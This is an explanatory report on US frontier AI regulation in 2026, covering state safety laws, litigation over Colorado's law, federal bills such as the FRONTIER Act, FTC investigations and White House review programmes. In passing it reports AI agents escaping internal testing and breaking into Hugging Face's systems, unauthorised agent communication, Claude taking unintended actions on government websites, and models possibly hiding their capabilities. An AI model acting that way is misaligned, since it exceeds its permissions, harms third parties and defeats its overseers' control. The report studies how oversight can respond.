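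The order's last main task was to recommend that Congress adopt a national framework preempting conflicting state laws. The White House released the recommendation in March, and Axios describes it as a four-page list of priorities, not a detailed plan. Under the order, it could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, state governments' own purchase and use of AI, or computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms). The White House could add further exceptions. The listed exceptions do not include catastrophic risk, so they do not protect the frontier laws. They apply only to the recommendation, so they do not stop the task force from challenging a child safety law.

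Axios reports that the White House has also intervened informally with legislators in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked. Such interventions need no legal authority and leave nothing for a court to review. They may matter more to an advocate with a bill in a Republican state than anything the task force has filed.

### The fight over Colorado's AI law

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers and users of AI systems for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general in federal court. The company made six constitutional claims based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

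The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side later that month. Its own claim relied on equal protection rather than preemption. It argued that the law unconstitutionally made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity (Justice Department, 2026). The motion was the administration's first move in court against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*.

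The two sides soon agreed to pause the case because legislators might change the law. At their joint request, a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties for any violation committed up to 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. The order did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

On 14 May Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The attorney general scheduled a hearing on rules under the new law for 26 October. The xAI case was still open at that point and enforcement remained suspended (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

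It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed to the repeal. Colorado had postponed the original law before xAI sued, so legislators evidently already had doubts about it. But the case shows that a challenger can benefit from suing without winning a ruling. A state that is unsure of its law may choose to rewrite it rather than defend it against both a developer and the federal government.

### Has anyone challenged a frontier safety law?

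As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The closest case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels it to speak in violation of the First. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) treats the complaint as a preview of constitutional arguments. A developer could make similar claims against SB 53's requirement to publish frameworks, although its trade secrets claim would be weaker because SB 53 allows redactions.

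xAI also sued Minnesota in July over a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. The Justice Department supported the company in a statement of interest, a brief that lets the government give its views without becoming a party, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports. On 4 September the judge refused a preliminary injunction. The main reasons were that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's enactment to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

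Developers may have held off on challenging the frontier laws in court because the laws require little that the largest companies weren't already doing. Suing over a safety law would also look bad after the break-ins of 2026. Developers could still sue when the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January, or when a state first seeks a penalty. They would probably object on speech and commerce grounds, which don't depend on preemption and so are available even if Congress never acts.

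### One national rule or many state rules?

The White House argues that state regulation creates 50 different regimes, which are hardest on start-ups, and that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. It also sees regulation as a handicap in competition with China. "It is pass/fail versus China," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said when Trump signed the order. National regulation has some advantages for frontier AI in particular, because a dangerous model threatens people in every state and the federal government has intelligence about foreign threats and weapons that no state office can match.

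The best reply to the patchwork argument is that only three states have frontier laws, and New York rewrote its law to match California's. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls that change an example of the "Sacramento Effect". The laws' revenue thresholds also spare most start-ups. The argument is stronger against the hundreds of state bills on chatbots, hiring and other uses of AI, which affect many smaller businesses. It could also become stronger against the frontier laws if New York's new office writes rules that other states don't follow.

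When others call for a national rule, supporters of state regulation reply that none exists. If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, developers would no longer have to publish frameworks or report incidents at all. States can also correct their laws faster than Congress can, and a state attorney general can enforce them when federal officials prefer not to act. *The Law of Preemption* (2020), from the National Association of Attorneys General, cites concerns that the spread of preemptive federal law has made it harder for states to govern as politically accountable bodies.

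The strongest answer to this is that California's choices affect other states. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state, so a strict rule in one large state can become a national rule that voters elsewhere had no say in. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem, because a company that has to publish a document in California can still sell its model in Texas. A ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, would make the problem much more serious.

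Advocates can support a federal law without supporting preemption. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). A federal floor could provide one while letting states go further. However, developers have less reason to support a floor, because they would take on federal duties without escaping the state ones. Some legislators have therefore proposed combining federal duties with limits on state laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would also bar state laws targeting model development for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. For safety advocates,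 the value of such a trade depends on whether the federal duties are stronger than the state laws they would replace, and on what happens if Congress fails to update those duties within the three years.

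## What would the bills before Congress do?

The main federal bills would extend nationwide much of what California, New York and Illinois already require of frontier developers. The newer bills would also let the federal government halt a dangerous model, which none of those states can do under its frontier law. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

The sponsors of the bills before Congress have changed their position on preemption since the House draft of June. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three leading bills as of December would preempt stronger state laws.

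### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. Its frontier provisions resembled California's SB 53. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The main addition compared with SB 53 was an outside audit twice a year, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports.

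In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call notes that the text did not distinguish this from preempting them.

This trade drew most of the safety groups' criticism. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft within hours.

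### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and moved the frontier provisions into a separate bill with narrower preemption, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. They announced this bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Two days later they introduced it as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

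The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides companies into three tiers. Companies in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below them.

- A frontier developer meets the same computing threshold as in the state laws. It must publish a transparency report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an auditor every year.
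- A very large frontier developer had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. It must also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

A company has to meet both the revenue and spending tests, so one that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a safety framework. A spending test alone could have covered the well-funded laboratories that California's revenue test misses. The regulator could raise these thresholds and the computing threshold, but could not lower them as training becomes more efficient.

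The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. Losing control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does the theft of its weights. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, although it could have argued about the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. OpenAI's staff opened a security incident on 5 July. If what they knew that day met this standard, the report would have been due on 8 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began.

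### Who would judge a developer's precautions?

The annual audit for large developers would check whether they had followed their own frameworks, much as under the Illinois law. In the broader assessments for very large developers, an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department but hired by the developer, would examine the company's unredacted documents, staff and systems, including its internal use of models. It would report to the company and the government at least every six months.

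The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the company's precautions. This test could permit a lot of risk. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $10 billion, so a developer that forecast $20 billion in benefits could argue that the model passed. The assessor could reject the forecast, but there is no established method for estimating either the benefits or the expected loss.

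A developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor how it would respond to any recommended corrections. The assessor would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. The July text penalises a developer for denying access or failing to file a response, but it doesn't require the developer to make the corrections. A developer could publish an unfavourable report, change nothing and apparently comply, as long as it followed its framework and the framework met federal minimums. The published report could still help an attorney general or an injured person build a case against the developer.

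The bill would also protect licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. That might attract more firms to the work, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful. The government could revoke the licence of an assessor that failed to do its job or lost its independence from the industry.

Both the US attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and for injunctions requiring compliance. But if federal officials sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

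### The Office of AI Security

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run this system. The Under Secretary's office would license assessors, set minimum requirements for frameworks, and receive incident reports. It would have 180 days to write the main rules, a short time for a federal agency that must also take public comments.

The July text barely describes the office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only a single line, in the list of definitions, creates it. The Commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, with no mention of Senate confirmation. The bill authorises no funding, and the only fees it allows would pay for the register of developers. It doesn't specify how the office would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already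 tests frontier models. Without enough expert staff, the office might have to rely on the private assessors it is supposed to supervise.

### Emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover training and internal use as well as release.

The secretary would start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have to justify the order there. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making new findings. The developer would have to wait for a final order before going to court, except to bring constitutional claims. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day,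 and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The threshold for using this power is high, because the bill defines catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage figures as the state laws. The harm caused by the agents that broke into Hugging Face fell far short of those figures. To halt the agents, the secretary would have needed evidence that they might soon cause much greater harm.

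The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model on the grounds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but it would make the public depend on one cabinet member's willingness to act.

The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, also includes an emergency power. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would combine it with safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks on developers' work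 and civil penalties, and the sponsors promise developers due process. How useful the power would be depends on how much proof of danger officials would need and how quickly a developer could get an order suspended.

### Bills in the Senate

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed stronger control over releases. Hashim and colleagues explain that his MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get government approval before releasing one. Officials have to act to stop a model under an emergency power, whereas a licence requirement keeps it unreleased until they approve it, so delay harms the developer instead of the public. However, a licence that applied only at release would not prevent a model from breaking into another company's systems during testing.

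Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department programme that would test for dangers such as loss of control. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress.

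A third Senate proposal would pair tough federal rules with preemption of state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in September that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Their draft would also let the government block unsafe models.

### What would happen to the state laws?

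The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act's July text would bar states from enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

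This is narrower than the June draft's ban on state laws about AI development, but it has no expiry date. States could still apply general laws to developers, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. California could probably continue its lawsuit accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, because laws against deceptive business practices don't target AI developers.

A more serious problem is that the state duties could disappear before the federal ones began. The July text doesn't delay preemption, but it would give developers at least a year after enactment to publish federal frameworks and hire auditors, and it would give the government 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. A court might have to decide whether "new" obligations include those that states had already imposed, although the sponsors' summary suggests that they do.

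Trahan released a revised version on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues list it among the three bills that leave stronger state laws in place, and call the change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". For safety advocates, the change removes the main drawback of supporting the bill, but it also gives developers less reason to accept it.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July text) | SAFE AI Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
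|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Frontier developers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations |
| Who tests or checks | Outside auditors | Outside auditors; licensed assessors for the largest companies | Outside evaluators under a new Commerce Department regulator | Energy Department |
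| What developers must report | Safety frameworks and incidents | Frameworks, model reports, audit results and incidents | Frameworks and incidents | Code, data, weights and other details on request |
| Who can order corrections or a halt | Courts, if a company breaks the rules | Courts, if a company breaks the rules; Commerce secretary in an emergency | Federal government in an emergency | No release without taking part in testing |
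| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for violating an emergency order | Civil penalties | At least $1 million a day |
| Effect on state law | Three-year ban on laws regulating AI development | Overrides state frontier laws; the November revision leaves stronger ones in place | A floor | No preemption clause |

### Too much regulation or too little?

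Opponents of strict rules worry that audits and approvals would slow American companies but not their foreign competitors. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that it covers only a handful of companies. In a statement from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin said the Act would spare smaller firms "unnecessary federal red tape".

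The cost of the assessments is not a strong objection. A company in the top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, so a $10 million assessment would cost it about 0.3% of an average year's spending. Delay could cost far more, especially under a licensing system with slow or understaffed reviewers. Foreign companies that operate in the US market would legally have the same duties, but officials would find it hard to inspect a laboratory in China or recall a model whose weights anyone can download.

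Safety groups have the opposite complaint. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said the draft did too little to justify preempting the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the July bill's preemption and its lack of a route for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. The July bill also would not stop a company from training ever more capable models unless officials found an imminent danger, and that finding might come too late if a model had learned to hide what it could do.

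Developers are also lobbying for their own versions. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Even without a preemption clause, a weak federal law could do harm by giving Congress a reason to consider the problem solved.

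### The outlook for 2027

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Republicans will no longer control both chambers. In any chamber where Democrats have a majority, they will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and votes and can usually subpoena companies. Democrats will then be able to investigate developers without the president's consent. A bill that only preempts state laws will be harder to pass.

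Passing a law will still take support from both parties. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and President Trump can veto legislation until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

A presidential veto of a safety bill is less certain than it would have been a year ago. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They say Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. But the president's cooperation would still matter after a bill passed. The FRONTIER Act, for example, allows the Commerce secretary to halt a dangerous model but doesn't require it.

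Senators also disagree about whether to create a select committee on AI. The subject now falls to several committees, including Commerce, Judiciary and Armed Services. A select committee could build expertise and investigate companies across those committees' jurisdictions, but it would take influence from existing chairs. Select committees often lack the power to send bills to the full Senate, so advocates might still have to go through the Commerce Committee to get a law passed.

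Congress can also pass AI measures as part of the annual defence bill. It has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members attach measures to it that might not pass alone. The National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, became law this way on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode Trump's December 2020 veto of the defence bill. Opponents of state regulation can use the bill too, and in 2025 Republicans tried to add preemption to it. A clause added in the final negotiations may leave advocates only days to respond.

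## What can federal agencies do under laws that already exist?

Federal agencies can already investigate frontier developers, act against misleading claims about safety and restrict exports of AI chips. But no existing statute clearly lets an agency block a model's release in the United States because the model is dangerous. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone furthest in using its current powers. It is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not appear to have brought a case against either over the incidents of 2026.

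### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It applies to most businesses, whatever technology they sell.

A practice is deceptive if a company says or omits something material in a way that is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. Something is material if it is likely to affect consumers' choices about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A company can also break the law by making a factual claim without having a reasonable basis for it at the time.

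A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice can meet this test even if the company said nothing false.

The FTC has applied the deception test to claims about AI and safety. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating what its scanners could detect. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

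### From investigation to order

FTC investigations usually begin in private, sometimes after a complaint or a news report. A company that receives a civil investigative demand can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

The commissioners then vote on whether to sue or settle, unless the staff close the case first. In a settlement, the company accepts a set of binding restrictions called a consent order, usually without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC takes public comments on the order for 30 days before making it final. Such orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments.

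If the case doesn't settle, the FTC can bring it before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. Unlike a private plaintiff, the FTC generally doesn't have to show irreparable harm to get a preliminary injunction.

The FTC's power to take money is weaker. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court stopped it from using its main injunction power to recover consumers' losses. Violating a final order can bring a penalty of over $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. The main financial threat to a frontier developer from a consent order would therefore be the penalty for breaking it.

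### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls this the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents. The inquiry had begun in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

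On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands. An FTC spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News, but the details come from a single unnamed source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations.

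The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case. To bring one, its lawyers would need to compare the companies' public statements with their internal records. Records from outside organisations could help them check the companies' claims.

*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC. By early December, after seven weeks, no complaint or settlement appears to have followed. These investigations often take more than a year and may not lead to a case. An earlier FTC investigation into OpenAI, opened in 2023 over data security and false statements about people, does not appear to have led to one.

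### Would a false claim of safe testing break the law?

Suppose a developer says on its website that it tests dangerous models in environments isolated from the internet, and one of the models then gets online and breaks into another company's systems.

A deception case depends partly on how the developer worded its claim. "Safety is our top priority" is probably too vague to be false, but the FTC can check a claim that an AI system is isolated. One escape doesn't prove that such a claim was misleading, because good security sometimes fails. The case would be stronger if the developer had kept making the claim after warnings that it was wrong. OpenAI later traced its agents' unauthorised communication back to May, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion. What its staff knew at the time would be important evidence.

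Materiality would be harder to prove. The developer could argue that people who use a chatbot to plan dinner don't choose it based on how the company tests unreleased models. The FTC would answer that it presumes explicit claims are material, and that a bank or hospital sharing its data might care a good deal whether the developer can contain its own models. The FTC protects business customers as well as individuals.

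An unfairness case would focus on the testing itself. Stolen credentials, exposed data and clean-up costs can all count as injury, and the victims had no way to opt out of the testing. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue an unfairness claim against a hotel group whose weak security had exposed customers' payment details. The developer would point to the benefits of testing its models' hacking ability. The FTC could reply that better isolation would have preserved most of those benefits at a modest cost. The FTC would still have to show that the injury was substantial, which may be difficult if the intruder reached only a few datasets.

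Catastrophic risk fits the unfairness test less well, because the injury has to be at least "likely". In a 2016 case against LabMD, a medical testing company that had exposed patient records, the FTC said a practice could be unfair if the possible injury was large, even if its probability was low. A federal appeals court doubted that reading when it put the FTC's order on hold. Its final decision in 2018 did not decide the question, but threw out the order because the order required LabMD to have reasonable security without specifying what that meant. An order requiring a developer to "test models safely" could fail for the same reason. An order requiring specific network controls, logs and outside checks would be less likely to fail.

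A deception case is therefore probably easier to win than an unfairness case, but a developer could comply with a narrow deception order by deleting the claim. An unfairness order could require it to change its testing. The state frontier laws make deletion harder because they require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which the FTC can compare with what the companies do. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also act if a developer misled investors.

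### What CAISI can and cannot do

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, relies on agreements with developers. It signed the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

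The agreements allow testing before and after release. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, says CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do without its usual refusals. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can be classified.

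But CAISI has no legal power to delay a release. NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it could warn the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer could still release the model or stop cooperating. The developer's main reasons not to would be to protect its reputation, keep government contracts and avoid harsher rules.

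CAISI's findings could still put pressure on developers if the public saw them. However, in June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although it had appointed a new director that spring.

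The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The center's officials have been reporting informally to a White House office at the administration's request, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). This might get test results to people with more power to act on them, but it also makes it easier for political appointees to influence which models the center tests and what it concludes.

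### The White House's voluntary reviews

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gives the government a role before AI models are released. The National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

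Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", comparing the plan to the agency that approves new medicines. But the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or other approval before release. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14.

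*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the order creates a substantial system for reviewing models, even though participation is voluntary. Congress or a later president could build on this system, but it currently has two large gaps. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The access period is also tied to release, whereas the Hugging Face intrusion happened during a developer's internal testing.

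The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A developer whose model escapes from a test is unlikely to face prosecution, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intentional access without permission. A developer that knew its agents were inside someone else's systems and let them continue would be more likely to face it.

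On 29 September, after the summer's incidents, Trump signed a second executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

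The administration became more demanding in October, when its new Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, told the whole industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. This came after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on government websites. Congress has passed no law requiring this, or the outside audits that the SI Force has since demanded, so a court probably would not enforce either instruction. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the SI Force, as Curi notes, so a developer that ignored its instructions would be defying an official who is already investigating the industry.

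### Chips and the Defense Production Act

The Commerce Department has much firmer legal powers over exports. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require a licence to send advanced chips abroad, and it can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. It can also act quickly, because export rules are largely exempt from the usual requirement to take public comments first. In November it issued an interim final rule to close a loophole in its controls on AI chips, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026).

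These controls mainly limit what foreign companies can train. An American developer doesn't need an export licence to buy chips for a data centre in Texas. The government has more influence over developers that want to build data centres abroad, since it could make an export licence conditional on how well they protect their model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

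The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, briefly gave the government a way to monitor domestic developers. The act lets the government demand information about industries that matter to national defence, and President Biden used that power for the reporting requirement in his 2023 executive order. Developers above the order's computing threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

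A future president could try this again, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act. Developers might argue that a law about industrial supplies does not authorise permanent monitoring of AI models, and no court has settled that question. Even if courts upheld the rule, it would only give the government information. The act's better-known power lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. That could help it obtain a model, but would be an awkward way to keep one off the market.

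### What an outsider can do

Advocates can use several formal procedures to press an agency to act. Most cost little to start, but they differ in what the agency must do in response.

| Step | Who can take it | What the agency must do | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a complaint about a company | Anyone | Usually nothing | Almost never anything |
| Petition for a new rule | Anyone | Decide within a reasonable time and explain a refusal | A decision, or a new one if the reasons were unlawful |
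| Comment on a proposed rule | Anyone | Respond to significant points in the final rule | Cancellation of a rule that ignored them |
| Request records | Anyone | Normally respond within 20 working days | Release of records that no exemption covers |
| Sue over unreasonable delay | A person or group with standing | Defend the delay | A decision by a certain date |

A complaint works best when it gives an agency evidence or a legal theory that its staff can use. In March 2023, for example, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further releases of its GPT models. Four months later, news outlets reported the FTC's first investigation of the company. The complaint may have contributed to that investigation, but the FTC never halted a release.

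A petition gives advocates more legal leverage, because they can challenge a refusal in court. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency had given unlawful reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The decision came about seven and a half years after the petition and required the agency only to reconsider.

Advocates could petition the FTC for a rule against false claims about AI testing. The rule would let the FTC seek civil penalties for a first violation, which it generally cannot do now. But Congress requires the FTC to follow an unusually slow procedure when it writes consumer protection rules, and opponents would argue that any new rule exceeds the agency's authority.

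When an agency doesn't answer a petition, advocates can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act, but courts tolerate long delays. In 2004 a federal appeals court ordered the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to respond to a petition about dams after more than six years of silence, but left it free to deny the petition. The agency must also have a legal duty to take the particular step the plaintiff wants, and an executive order's deadlines don't normally create one. By its own terms, for example, the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

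### The fight over the secret framework

The government finished its framework for reviewing models in the summer but did not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It then sued to enforce its request, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Its complaint called the arrangements a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

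In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of records, including the framework itself, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement with the group that month. On 30 October the administration withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

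The government cited three exemptions for the framework, which cover classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged internal documents. The third exemption looks weak if the framework is final, because courts don't generally let agencies hide a policy they have adopted by calling it internal deliberation. But the government needs only one valid exemption to withhold each passage, and judges usually defer to officials on what must be classified for national security. The suit has at least forced the government to list the records, so advocates and members of Congress can ask for specific ones.

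### Why courts rarely force an agency to enforce the law

The main obstacle for someone who wants an agency to stop a company is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for lethal injection. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court ruled that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

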